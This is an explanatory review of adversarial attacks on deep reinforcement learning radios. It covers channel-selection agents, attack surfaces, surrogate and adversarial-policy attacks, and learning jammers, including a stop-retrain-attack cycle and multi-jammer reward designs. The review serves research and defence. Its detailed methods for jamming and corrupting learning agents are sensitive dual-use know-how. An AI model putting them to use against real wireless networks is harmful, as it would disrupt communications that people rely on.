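# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents in wireless and cognitive radio networks: attackers and defenders

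## How does a radio learn which channel to use?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high scores more likely. Since the late 2010s, wireless researchers have used it to build radios and network controllers that choose their own channels and transmission power. In an adversarial attack, an attacker tries to make such an agent choose badly by jamming its transmissions, falsifying what it senses, or corrupting the scores it learns from. These attacks are easier to understand after seeing how an agent works without interference, and the simplest case is a radio choosing a channel.

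### Borrowed spectrum

Regulators traditionally assign each band of radio spectrum to a licensed user, and some bands then sit idle much of the time while others are congested. Cognitive radios are designed to use this idle spectrum by sensing their surroundings and adapting their transmissions to what they find. As Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Securing Cognitive Radio Networks against Primary User Emulation Attacks*, the licensed or *primary user* (a television broadcaster, for instance) keeps its priority. An unlicensed *secondary user* may transmit only in the "holes" that the primary user leaves, and must move elsewhere when the primary user returns. Choosing channels from moment to moment, instead of holding a fixed assignment, is called *dynamic spectrum access*. The two networks normally exchange no information, so the secondary user gets no notice of when a channel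 will become free.

Other devices can also cause interference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Multichannel Access in Wireless Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of low-power sensor radios, which share the 2.4 GHz band with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and microwave ovens. A single source of interference can disrupt several of the sensors' channels at once, so the channels become good or bad together, in patterns the radio does not know beforehand.

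Suppose that 16 channels take turns in being good, one at a time. A radio that stays on one channel or picks at random succeeds in one slot out of 16, but a radio that knows the order can do far better. Let p be the probability that the good state moves on to the next channel in a given slot, and score each success +1 and each failure −1. Choosing the channel after the currently good one then scores 2p − 1 on average, choosing the currently good channel again scores 1 − 2p, and any other choice scores −1. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that, when p is at least one half, the best rule is to move to the next channel after every success and stay put after every failure. Below one half, the radio should do the reverse. To follow this rule, the radio needs to know only the starting point, whether p is above or below one half, and the order, which for 16 channels is one of about 1.3 trillion possibilities.

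Older general-purpose rules need more information, because they rely on the probabilities with which channels change state. The *myopic policy* picks the channel most likely to be good right now, and the *Whittle index policy* gives every channel a score and picks the highest. The Whittle index is not defined for channels whose states depend on one another. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested an adapted version that estimated the probabilities from 10,000 slots of observations per channel. It still performed much worse than their learning agent on these take-turns patterns, because it treated every channel as independent.

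A fixed choice sometimes works well, though. The same team recorded about 17 hours of transmissions between two sensor radios 20 metres apart, on a floor with eight Wi-Fi access points. Eight of the 16 channels were so much better than the rest that a radio could have picked any of them and stayed there with good results. The researchers removed those eight to make the test harder. On the remaining eight, their agent earned an accumulated reward of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the Whittle heuristic and −2.17 for random choice. Learning therefore helps mainly when the spectrum is crowded and correlated, and a radio hardly needs it when a few channels stay clean.

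### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone, and a *reward*, which is the number the agent learns to maximise. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it knows to what it does. Since a reward now may cost rewards later, the agent maximises a discounted sum,

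r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the value in the 2018 experiments, a success ten slots ahead counts for about a third of a success now.

For a radio with N channels, the state is the condition of every channel, good or bad, so there are 2^N possible states, or 65,536 for 16 channels. In each slot, the radio tunes to one channel and learns only whether that one was good. The problem is therefore a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The agent receives an *observation*, which reveals only part of the state, and has to infer the rest. In principle it could keep a probability for each of the 65,536 states, update them all after every slot and plan accordingly, but the computation becomes too large. Nobody expects a fast general method for this class of problems. The solver that Wang, Liu and colleagues tried had full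 knowledge of how the channels behaved, and it still ran out of time once there were more than five channels.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning estimates a good policy from experience instead of computing the best one from a model. *Q-learning* does this by keeping a number Q(x, a) for each situation x and action a. The number stands for the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation x and acts as well as possible from then on. For the radio, x is its recent history: the channels it tried over the last M slots, and how each attempt went. After every slot the agent corrects one entry:

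Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, x′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available to the agent there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent predicted and what it has now found.

Suppose the entry for channel 5 is 2.0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. For simplicity, suppose also that the best entry in the new situation is 3.0 whether or not the transmission succeeds. A success gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7 and raises the entry to 2.17. A failure gives a target of −1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 1.7 and lowers it to 1.97. The formula has no term for the cause of a failure, so a jammed channel and a naturally bad one lead to the same correction.

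An agent that always took the action with the highest Q value would never learn more about channels it had rated poorly. The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means occasionally trying random actions to find better ones. Under the *epsilon-greedy* rule, the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q value. Wang, Liu and colleagues set ε at 0.1.

In its original form Q-learning stores its numbers in a table, which is hopeless here. One slot has 2N possible outcomes (N channels, each good or bad), so a history of 16 slots on 16 channels can take about 10²⁴ forms. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, which the company DeepMind developed in 2013 for playing Atari video games, replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the history as input and puts out one Q value per channel. Training adjusts its weights θ to shrink the squared error

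( y − Q(x, a; θ) )²,  with  y = r + γ max Q(x′, a′; θ_old)

where θ_old is an earlier version of the same weights. The agent also keeps a store of past experience, up to a million slots in the 2018 design, and trains on random batches of 32. Consecutive slots resemble one another too closely, and learning from them in order makes training unstable. With two hidden layers of 200 neurons, this network matched the optimal rule on the 16-channel take-turns patterns without anyone having given it the order.

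*Actor-critic* methods split the work between two networks. The actor turns the history into a score for each channel, and the scores add up to 1. The critic estimates V(x), the discounted reward that the agent can expect from situation x onwards. After each slot the agent computes the *temporal-difference error*

δ = r + γ V(x′) − V(x)

which is positive when the slot went better than the critic expected. Training changes the critic so as to make δ² smaller. It moves the actor's weights by

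θ ← θ + α δ ∇ log π(x, a)

where π(x, a) is the actor's score for the channel it chose, and ∇ (the gradient) gives the direction in weight space that raises this score fastest. Choices that turned out better than expected become more likely, and disappointing ones less likely.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2019) compared the two designs in *A Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Multichannel Access*. With 16 channels, the DQN did slightly better when the pattern advanced reliably. With 64 channels, the DQN failed at every switching probability they tried, while the actor-critic agent kept working. The actor-critic agent also needed about 90% less time per decision at 16 channels, largely because it does not replay old experience.

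### The sixteen-channel victim

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) used this actor-critic agent as the *victim agent*, the target of their attacks, in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper reports one of the field's founding experiments.

There are 16 channels, and two of them are good in each slot. At the start of a slot, the pattern of good channels advances to its next state with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays the same. Every channel is good equally often. The agent picks one channel and receives +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. It records the slot as a row of 16 numbers, with the reward in the position of the chosen channel and zeros, meaning "no information", in the other 15. The agent chooses using only the latest 16 rows, which form a grid of 256 numbers, at most 16 of which carry information.

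The victim trained for 500,000 slots. With exploration switched off, it then picked a good channel about 95% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choice. With exploration on at ε = 0.1, its accuracy was over 85%.

Both figures are close to what one should expect. If the pairs of good channels do not overlap from one state to the next, even a radio that knew the order perfectly could not beat 95%, because the pattern fails to advance in one slot out of 20 and that slot cannot be predicted from the past. With exploration, the agent follows its policy nine times in ten and guesses the tenth time, which gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 12.5%, or about 87%. Exploration therefore lowers the success rate by about eight percentage points under normal conditions, but it also keeps the agent trying channels that its policy would ignore, which helps it adapt if the pattern changes.

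### What an attacker can use

In this experiment, the radio's choice of channel does not affect how the channels change. The optimal rule for a known order also depends on this assumption. An adversary breaks it, and several ordinary features of the set-up make this easier.

Because the medium is shared, anyone with a transmitter in range can turn a good channel into a bad one without touching the radio's software. The learning algorithm then receives the same −1 reward that a bad channel would have produced.

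Feedback to the sender also travels over the air. A sender usually learns whether its packet arrived from a short acknowledgement that the receiver sends back. Wang, Zhong and colleagues assume that their attacker can tell, from acknowledgements or signal levels, whether it hit the victim's channel and whether the transmission got through. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, similarly assume an attacker that overhears the data rates receivers report. A real eavesdropper might learn less than these papers assume.

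Lost feedback can also leave the sender and receiver on different channels. In the 2018 design, each runs a copy of the network, and both must choose the same channel. They start from the same random seed and use acknowledgements to keep their histories identical. If an acknowledgement is lost, the copies can diverge. The sender can then switch to a trusted channel and wait for the receiver to reach it through random exploration. Wang, Liu and colleagues put the expected wait at N / (ε g (1 − l)) slots, where g is the probability that the trusted channel is good and l is the probability of losing an acknowledgement. For 16 channels and ε = 0.1, that is at least 160 slots.

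The victim also becomes easier to predict as it learns. Once it has mastered a nearly periodic pattern, its own behaviour is nearly periodic, and the actor's highest score can come close to 1, which leaves little doubt about its next move. Wang, Zhong and colleagues trained a second actor-critic agent to predict and jam the victim.

Finally, the victim keeps learning after deployment, because channel patterns can change. When Zhong and colleagues changed the pattern in the middle of a run, the average reward of every agent fell below zero at once and recovered only as the agents relearned. But the agent also learns from failures that a jammer has caused, so each jammed transmission spoils the current slot and also pushes the agent away from a channel that was good.

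Some designs avoid this weakness. The basic DQN of Wang, Liu and colleagues stops learning once its policy is good enough, and an adaptive version resumes learning only when the reward falls by a set amount. The agents of Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar stop training once a central unit has sent each transmitter its copy of the network. While an agent's weights are frozen, a jammer cannot teach it the wrong behavior, but the agent also cannot learn a new channel pattern.

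### Other jobs for the same kind of agent

Channel choice is the textbook case, but researchers have given such agents many other tasks. The agents of Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar also control transmission power. Each has 21 possible actions (sending on one of four channels at one of five power levels, or staying silent), and the reward is the total data rate of all links. Nokia has trained a variant of the DQN in simulation as a scheduler, which decides which phones get which part of the available frequencies, and used imitation learning to avoid the harm random exploration would do to the network. Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *Cells on Autopilot*, tune the settings by which phones choose a cell. Agents can also divide capacity among network slices, the virtual networks that share one physical network. Learned control has reached live networks in link adaptation, which sets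 the transmission rate to suit current radio conditions. Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale trials on T-Mobile's live 5G traffic in May 2026, with close to 10% better spectral efficiency and up to 15% higher download throughput than rule-based methods. According to Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network*, BT followed a September 2026 trial in North London with commercial deployment across the city, and puts the average gain in download throughput at 26%. These are the companies' own figures. Ericsson describes its software as a neural network that predicts radio conditions, which need not involve reinforcement learning. *ARIADNE* (2026) does use reinforcement learning for link adaptation. It describes an agent that learned from over-the-air measurements on a 5G testbed, but leaves testing that agent in control of a live link to future work.

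## Who attacks whom, and what can each side see and change?

A radio choosing channels and a controller dividing up a cell's capacity both repeatedly observe, act, collect a reward and adjust their policy. An attacker can interfere with several of these steps, and its position determines which ones. A distant transmitter shares only the radio spectrum with the victim. A dishonest fellow user may also exchange measurements or training results with the victim. A program inside the network controller may handle the victim's data directly, and a supplier may have built the policy itself.

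### Where an attacker can get in

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, list five points of attack: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the store of past experience, and the actuator that carries out the agent's actions. The trained policy is also open to attack because someone has to deliver it.

Anyone in range can access the radio environment, which is all a distant transmitter can reach directly. Each jammed slot also indirectly corrupts the agent's observation, reward and training data, but the jammer has no fine control over any of them.

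Behzadan and Munir write an observation as o = s + α, where s is the true state and α is sensor noise. An attacker who targets the sensors chooses α. A distant transmitter has only a little control over it. It can make an idle channel seem occupied by adding energy or imitating the primary user, but adding energy will not make a busy channel look idle. When radios pool their sensing results, a fellow user has more control because it can report false ones. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, call such attacks "malicious communications", and one of their examples is an attack on a central agent that relies on reports from many sensors. A program inside the controller may have the most control. Open RAN, a cellular network design with open interfaces, lets operators run third-party control programs, called xApps, on the network's near-real-time controller. An xApp with permission to overwrite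 the measurements that another xApp learns from could set them to any value.

An attacker can often interfere with the reward fairly easily. A channel-picking radio computes its reward from acknowledgements, so a transmitter that blocks an acknowledgement makes a success look like a failure. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Sarkar and colleagues that delays rewards at random or leaves some out, without falsifying them. It reduced DQN agents to nearly random play on Atari games. A more selective version got the agent to take the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the situations it targeted.

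To change the action itself, an attacker needs access to the path between the agent's decision and the hardware that executes it. A compromised device or controller program might provide that access. A distant jammer can make a transmission fail, but it cannot move the transmission to another channel.

Training data and finished policies are mostly exposed to insiders. Fellow users can reach the data if many radios train a shared model together. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on such *federated* learning, where agents train locally and a server merges the results, a few malicious agents could spoil the merged policy for everyone. A supplier can alter the data, the training procedure or the weights. It can also plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input.

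### What the attacker knows, and what it can spend

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the victim's network and its weights, and can calculate which small change to the input would do the most harm. In a *black-box* attack it knows neither. It may then train a *surrogate model*, a network of its own that stands in for the victim, and calculate the change on that. If π̃ is the surrogate, o the victim's observation and a* the best action, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

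minimise π̃(a* | o + δ)  subject to  |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where ε is the largest change allowed in any one number. This works because perturbations often transfer between networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed on Atari games that a perturbation built against one policy also disrupts others trained for the same task. In their own earlier experiment, Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of perturbations carried over from one DQN to another.

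Papers use "black-box" for attackers with very different amounts of information, so two results with that label may not be comparable. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it for an attacker that can query the victim and see its outputs. They call an attacker "grey-box" if it has limited knowledge of the victim and builds a surrogate. Wang, Zhong and colleagues use "black-box" for a jammer that knows nothing about the victim's network and observes one channel at a time.

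Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how little an attacker needs to know. Training a surrogate by imitation requires pairs of observations and actions, but one of their attackers had only the observations. It trained a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then chose perturbations that maximized the prediction error, making the agents' observations inconsistent with one another. In several of the 22 tasks, this matched or beat attacks that used an imitation surrogate, and observations from as few as 1,000 steps could be enough. Another attacker could read nothing and added fixed, mutually orthogonal patterns.

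Both of these attackers could still alter what the agents observed, and Andam and colleagues expressly leave open how an attacker would get that ability. Having this access is separate from knowing about the victims. Their blind attacker can write to the agents' inputs while knowing almost nothing about the agents, and a jammer might be unable to write to a radio's inputs even if it could predict the radio's every move.

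An attacker's budget limits how hard and how often it can attack. For a jammer, the budget consists of power, channels and time. The jammer of Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar has the same power limit as its victims and can hit two of four channels, while the jammer of Wang, Zhong and colleagues can hit one of 16. For an attacker that alters observations, the budget is ε and the share of observations it may alter. How the attacker uses its budget matters as much as the budget's size. Behzadan and Munir describe an Atari experiment in which Lin and colleagues attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action. Altering 25% of the observations in this way did as much damage as altering all of them.

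Surveys usually divide attacks into those during training, which change what the agent learns, and those during operation, which leave its policy unchanged. This distinction doesn't hold for a radio that keeps learning after deployment, because an attack during operation can also change what the radio learns.

Attackers also have different goals. Many try only to lower the victim's reward. Others try to force a particular action or to lead the victim step by step into a chosen state. Lin and colleagues led agents to the chosen state about 70% of the time in three of five Atari games. A passive attacker tries to copy the victim's policy by watching its behaviour without interfering, perhaps to prepare a later attack. A selfish user may not intend any harm. Standen and colleagues describe an adversarial agent whose main goal was to increase its own reward, with the loss to the others as a side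 effect. Any of these attackers may accept a smaller effect to stay hidden.

### From altered images to adversarial policies

Much of the theory of adversarial attacks comes from image classification, where the attacker has the image and can change any pixel by a small amount. The input to the 16-channel radio described earlier is a record of its own recent choices and results. This record is stored inside the radio, so a jammer can change an entry only by jamming the right channel in the right slot, and then only from +1 to −1. It cannot make the small changes assumed in that theory. Standen and colleagues found observation attacks only on continuous values, and they consider it unclear how well such attacks would work on discrete ones.

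The attacker also lacks the victim's weights, which it would need to calculate a gradient, and those weights change if the victim retrains. Both jamming papers by the Wang group give these limits as the reason for training an *adversarial policy* instead. This is a second agent that acts in the same environment as the victim and learns from experience which of its actions hurt the victim.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, developed the idea with simulated robots. They describe the contest as a game in which the next state depends on the actions of both players, T(s, a_adv, a_vic). They then hold the victim's policy π_vic fixed. Since the victim's action now comes from a rule that never changes, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

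T_adv(s, a_adv) = T(s, a_adv, a_vic),  with a_vic drawn from π_vic(· | s)

What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process with one player, and standard reinforcement learning can solve it without looking inside the victim.

In one of their games, a runner tries to get past a blocker. Against one particular runner, a normally trained blocker won 47% of the time and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner's network responded badly to observing these positions. When the researchers hid the adversarial blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. When they hid a normal blocker's position, that blocker's win rate rose to 78%. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win. The attackers trained for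 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

Learning jammers use the same training method, but they do not necessarily succeed for the same reason. The fallen robot succeeds only because the runner sees it. A jammed packet is lost however the radio's neural network responds, so a jammer can do well just by predicting the victim's behavior, without finding an input that confuses it. Jammers also have less information than the attacker in Gleave and colleagues' work, which could sample the victim's actions without limit and watch its body. A jammer has to infer the victim's choices from partial measurements.

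### What the defender has to work with

A defender usually sees the effects of an attack but not their cause. The 16-channel radio observes only one channel per slot, so after a failure it cannot check whether another channel would have worked. A central controller sees more, such as the data rates of all links, but those figures are unreliable if the attacker is a program that can edit them.

Gleave and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, rather than keep retraining it, so that it cannot develop new faults. This also lets an attacker study an unchanging model for as long as it likes. Retraining removes that advantage but lets the attacker influence the new training data. Standen and colleagues warn that training during operation must cope with such poisoning before it can count as an effective defence. Retraining may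 also protect only against the adversary used in training. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against one adversary, the victim learned to resist it, but running the attack again produced a new adversary that beat the victim.

The defender also cannot easily tell an attack from a change in its surroundings. A supervised classifier trains on data from a fixed source, so a shift in the data is a warning sign. Behzadan and Munir explain that this fails for reinforcement learning because exploration itself shifts the data, and many agents keep acting partly at random after training. A new interference pattern can cut a radio's reward as suddenly as a jammer does, so a method for separating the two has to use more than the size of the drop.

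Defenders, like attackers, differ in how much they know about the other side. Wang, Zhong and colleagues mostly assume that neither agent knows how the other's network is built, but they drop this assumption for one of their three defences, in which the victim practises against an imitation of the attacker.

### Four arrangements

Papers on "jamming and reinforcement learning" may describe quite different contests, depending on who adapts.

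| Arrangement | Who learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning radio against a fixed jammer | The radio | A jammer sweeps the channels in a set order, and the radio learns to avoid it (constructed example) |
| Learning jammer against a fixed policy | The jammer | Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar: the jammer trains on radios that have stopped learning |
| Two learners | Both | Wang, Zhong and colleagues: victim and jammer both retrain in response to each other |
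| Tampering with the learning process | The victim, from corrupted data | Sarkar and colleagues' delayed rewards, as Wu and colleagues describe them |

A radio facing the sweeping jammer has the same problem as one in an empty band with a regular channel pattern. A reactive jammer, which senses transmissions and responds by a fixed rule, is harder because the state of the channels depends on the radio's own choices, but the radio can still learn a stable pattern. Success against these jammers is weak evidence that a radio could handle attackers that learn, as the retrained robots of Gleave and colleagues show, because those robots had also adapted to a single fixed opponent.

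Experiments that pit a learning jammer against a fixed policy measure how exploitable that policy is, but they may overstate the harm to a radio that would have retrained. When both sides learn, the problem no longer reduces to a one-player problem, because each side's environment changes whenever the other updates. The outcome can then depend on how often each side updates. Tampering with a radio's learning has to be measured differently from either case, because the damage may continue after the attacker has left. Any jammer that faces a learning radio also tampers with its learning, even if the experiment doesn't measure that effect.

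### How the surveys classify attacks

Four general surveys provide most of the field's vocabulary, but a learning jammer is hard to classify in any of them. Behzadan and Munir describe the attacker most fully, by point of attack, knowledge, budget, phase, and whether it acts or only watches. They also note that the attacker need not be a learning agent, so their scheme can include fixed jammers. Ilahi and colleagues object that this first survey does not properly cover the main components of the learning process, and instead sort attacks by state, action, reward and model. Their scheme suits an attacker that changes one component at a time, but a jammer changes the state of a channel and, through it, the reward.

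Wu and colleagues sort work from 2021 to 2025 into the same four classes. They write that they know of no earlier comprehensive review of attacks on deep reinforcement learning, although the survey by Ilahi and colleagues appears to be one. Their review is mainly useful for its newer material on federated learning, delayed rewards and the copying of policies. The attacks in their summary table target games, simulated robots, vehicles and text generators, and none targets a radio.

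Standen and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's means of access, which suits radio better. The 2023 version of their survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025), has five classes: altering actions, altering observations, altering messages between agents, sending malicious messages, and "natural adversarial examples", which an attacker produces merely by acting in the shared environment. Adversarial policies belong to this last class, which they rate the most feasible but also the most difficult and the least effective. That ranking probably does not hold for jamming, where acting in the environment destroys the transmission directly. Standen and colleagues narrowed 350 papers to 57, starting from ten conferences on artificial intelligence and security and from papers citing a few well-known works.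 They did not search any wireless venue by name, and they left out attacks during training.

Their later work concentrates on messages. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) develops ways to choose which agent to attack, which message to alter and when. These choices made the attacks more effective in half of the 30 scenarios tested, all of them simulated navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks.

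## How does a jammer learn to block a radio it cannot see into?

A jammer has no access to the radio's neural network or record of past slots. The jammer and the radio also choose their channels at the same time, at the start of each slot, so the jammer has to predict the radio's choice. Wang, Zhong and colleagues used a second reinforcement learning agent to make this prediction and tested it against the 16-channel victim described earlier.

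### A reward for being on the same channel

The jammer has the same actor-critic design as its victim. It selects one of the 16 channels in each slot, keeps the same kind of record, filled with its own rewards, and learns by the same update rules. Only the reward is different:

| | Victim on a good channel | Victim on a bad channel |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer on the same channel | +1 | +0.5 |
| Jammer on another channel | −1 | −0.5 |

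On a bad channel the victim fails without any help, yet the jammer still loses half a point for being elsewhere. The reward therefore mainly measures how well the jammer predicts the victim. The damage it does matters only through the higher stakes on good channels. From the four values, the expected reward for selecting channel c is

E[r | c] = K + 2 P(victim on c, c good) + P(victim on c, c bad)

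where K is the same for every c. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the victim is on channel 3, which is good, and a 60% chance that it is on channel 7, which is bad. Selecting channel 3 adds 0.8 to K and selecting channel 7 adds 0.6, so the jammer does better on channel 3 even though the victim is more likely to be on the other one.

A jammed packet fails on any channel, so the jammer cannot tell from acknowledgements whether a hit should earn +1 or +0.5. The simulation gives the jammer this information.

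A victim is fairly easy to predict before anyone jams it. In a conference paper from the same project, *Adversarial Jamming Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Multichannel Access*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2020) also built a jammer around a small feed-forward network, which predicts the next channel from the last three. They trained it on 53 consecutive slots from an agent that stood in for the victim, and it then predicted 88% of new test cases correctly. Prediction becomes harder once jamming starts, because the victim keeps learning and each attack changes the behaviour that the jammer has learned to predict.

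### Stop, retrain, attack

To deal with this, the jammer switches between two modes. In listening mode it selects channels and learns from its reward but transmits nothing, so the victim carries on as usual. In attacking mode it jams the channel it selects. Wang, Zhong and colleagues call the resulting cycle *stop-retrain-attack*:

1. The jammer listens while the victim works normally, and learns its pattern.
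2. It starts jamming. Both agents keep learning, and the victim's accuracy drops.
3. Once the accuracy is below 30%, the jammer stops learning but goes on jamming.
4. When the accuracy climbs back above 30%, or when the cycle has lasted 2,000 slots, the jammer stops jamming and listens.
5. It reloads its original policy, retrains for 200 slots on the victim's current behaviour, and attacks again.

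The jammer stops learning in step 3 because a failing victim provides poor training data. The victim's weights are changing fast, so its behaviour has little stable pattern to learn. The victim also spends much of its time on bad channels, and the jammer still receives a reward of +0.5 for joining it there. A jammer that kept learning could follow the victim onto the bad channels and leave the good ones free, which would give the victim a chance to recover.

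In step 4, the jammer stops just as the victim begins to recover, because the victim is then forming a new policy that works around the jamming and that the jammer doesn't know. Once the jamming stops, the old policy earns good rewards again, so the victim's ability to adapt, which should help it escape, leads it back to that policy. This took very little time in the experiments. The jammer already knows the old policy and needs only a short retraining to catch up with any changes.

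### How far the radio's accuracy falls

The researchers first tested a victim with exploration switched off. Its policy collapsed as soon as the jamming began and recovered only briefly, after a few thousand slots. The researchers attribute these recoveries to the jammer's own exploration, because the jammer acts at random in 10% of slots.

They then used a victim that also explores in 10% of slots, which they consider a stronger opponent. Its accuracy was over 85% before the attack. Under the stop-retrain-attack cycle, it averaged 14% and was 20% or less about 80% of the time. The average is close to the 12.5% that random choice achieves without a jammer, so the attack removed nearly all the benefit of the victim's training. A jammer that picked one of the 16 channels at random would have done much less damage, because it would hit the victim in only one slot out of 16 and directly lower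 its accuracy by about five percentage points.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues found that the feed-forward jammer did less harm, mostly leaving the victim with 30% to 40% accuracy, while the actor-critic jammer left it with about 10%. However, the feed-forward jammer needed to observe only 50 to 100 slots before it could train or retrain, while the actor-critic jammer needed about 10,000 to reach a stable policy. In their later experiments with defences, Wang, Zhong and colleagues gave the actor-critic jammer 200,000 slots. If the channel pattern changes often, the feed-forward jammer could be more dangerous because it would be ready to attack again much sooner.

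### Jamming in 30% of slots

Constant jamming uses a lot of power, so Wang, Zhong and colleagues also tested a jammer that can transmit in no more than a fraction θ of the slots. It jams when the actor's highest score, which it treats as a measure of confidence, is above a threshold, and otherwise it listens. Once it has used up its allowance for a period of 1,000 slots, it stays silent until the next period. It then resets the threshold using the recorded scores. With θ = 0.3, the new threshold is roughly the 300th highest of the 1,000 scores.

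At θ = 0.3 the victim's accuracy was still only 34.6%, and raising θ further made little difference. The attacks never lasted more than ten slots in a row, and most often lasted just one. When the researchers tried a lower threshold, the jammer used more of its allowance, but the victim's accuracy went up. They attribute this to unnecessary extra attacks that made the jamming pattern easier for the victim to learn.

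The blocked slots account for only part of the lost accuracy. This follows from the paper's figures, though the paper does not make the calculation. Blocking 30% of slots can directly lower accuracy by at most 30 percentage points, from over 85% to about 55%. The remaining drop of about 20 points, to 34.6%, must come from the slots that the jammer left alone, which make up at least 70% of the total. The victim found a good channel in at most 49% of those slots (34.6 divided by 70), compared with over 85% before the attack.

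So the victim was choosing badly even when nobody was jamming it. Each blocked transmission pushes its policy away from a good channel. The resulting −1 also stays in the victim's record of the last 16 slots, where it can mislead the next few choices even if the weights do not change. The experiment does not show how much each effect contributes to the bad choices.

### Two links on four channels

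The victims in the 2021 experiment by Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar are two transmitter-receiver pairs that share four channels and also set their power. They have no fixed order of good channels to learn, because signal strength on each channel drifts over time and the links interfere with each other if they choose the same one. The experiment measures success by the sum rate, which is the sum of log₂(1 + SINR) over both links. SINR, the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, is the strength of the wanted signal divided by the strength of everything else the receiver picks up.

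In this model, a jammer reduces a link's rate without necessarily cutting the link off. If a signal arrives ten times as strong as the noise, the link's rate is log₂(11), or about 3.5. If a jammer's signal arrives just as strongly, the ratio of the signal to the combined noise and jamming is 10/11, and the rate drops to about 0.9.

The jammer is a deep Q-network that jams two of the four channels at full power, so it has six possible actions. Its reward is −r, where r is the sum rate it overhears. The reward reflects how much damage an attack did but not which channels the victims were using, and early in training the jammer rarely picks both of the right ones.

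To speed up learning, the jammer sometimes listens instead of jamming. In a listening slot, it measures the interference on all four channels and picks the two strongest, which the victims are most likely using. It then adds that pair to its training data as if it had been its own action, with a reward of 0. Jamming always earns −r, which is negative whenever the victims get any data through, so a reward of 0 marks the stored pair as the best choice available.

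When the jammer listens, the victims transmit undisturbed, and the jammer's input for later decisions contains only zeros for that slot. The jammer therefore never listens twice in a row, and its probability of listening falls from 25% to 2.5% over its first 20,000 slots.

After those 20,000 slots, the sum rate had fallen from 8.4 to less than 1.5. The victims had trained for 500,000 slots, 25 times as long. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar compared their jammer with an ideal one that always jams the victims' channels, which no real attacker could do, and with one that picks two channels at random. The learning jammer did worse than the random one at first, because it was exploring and listening, but ended up close to the ideal. The random jammer left the victims with a much higher sum rate, at most about 5.

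Even random jamming is effective here because the jammer blocks two channels, which is half the band, and so hits a given link in half of all slots. In the 16-channel experiment, the chance of a hit was one in 16. The 2021 victims had also stopped learning, which made them easier to predict. The jammer never stops training, because the sum rate rises sharply at once if it misses the victims' channels, whereas a link that picks the second-best channel loses little.

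### Several jammers at once

A single agent that jams several channels and sets the power on each has far more actions to explore than the six in the 2021 experiment. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications* (Dong, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) counts (NK)^X actions for N channels, K power levels and X simultaneous targets. With 15 channels, five power levels and four targets, that is 31,640,625. The formula counts the same set of targets in every possible order and allows repeated channels, but excluding both still leaves 853,125 actions. If four jammers each choose one channel and one power level, each has only 75 actions to learn about.

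Each jammer in their design trains its own Q-network and exchanges no messages with the others. Its only input is the SINR in the previous slot, and its reward is

rⱼ = B [log₂(1 + SNR) − log₂(1 + SINR)] − C Pⱼ

where B is the bandwidth, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio without any jamming, Pⱼ is the jammer's own power and C is the price of power. The term in brackets is the capacity that all the jammers together have taken from the link. Every jammer gets full credit for it but pays only for its own power. If another jammer has already blocked a channel, adding power there takes away little more capacity and still costs the full price. This gives the jammers a reason to spread out even though they do not communicate.

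The simulations use five channels and senders that follow fixed rules. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the SINR to less than half its value without jamming. For senders that use one channel at a time, the success rates in per cent were:

| Sender | Random | Greedy | One learner, one channel | One learner, several channels | Several learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps through the channels in order | 65.5 | 39.9 | 31.4 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
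| Jumps by a partly random rule | 47.7 | 57.0 | 35.1 | 66.6 | 75.3 |
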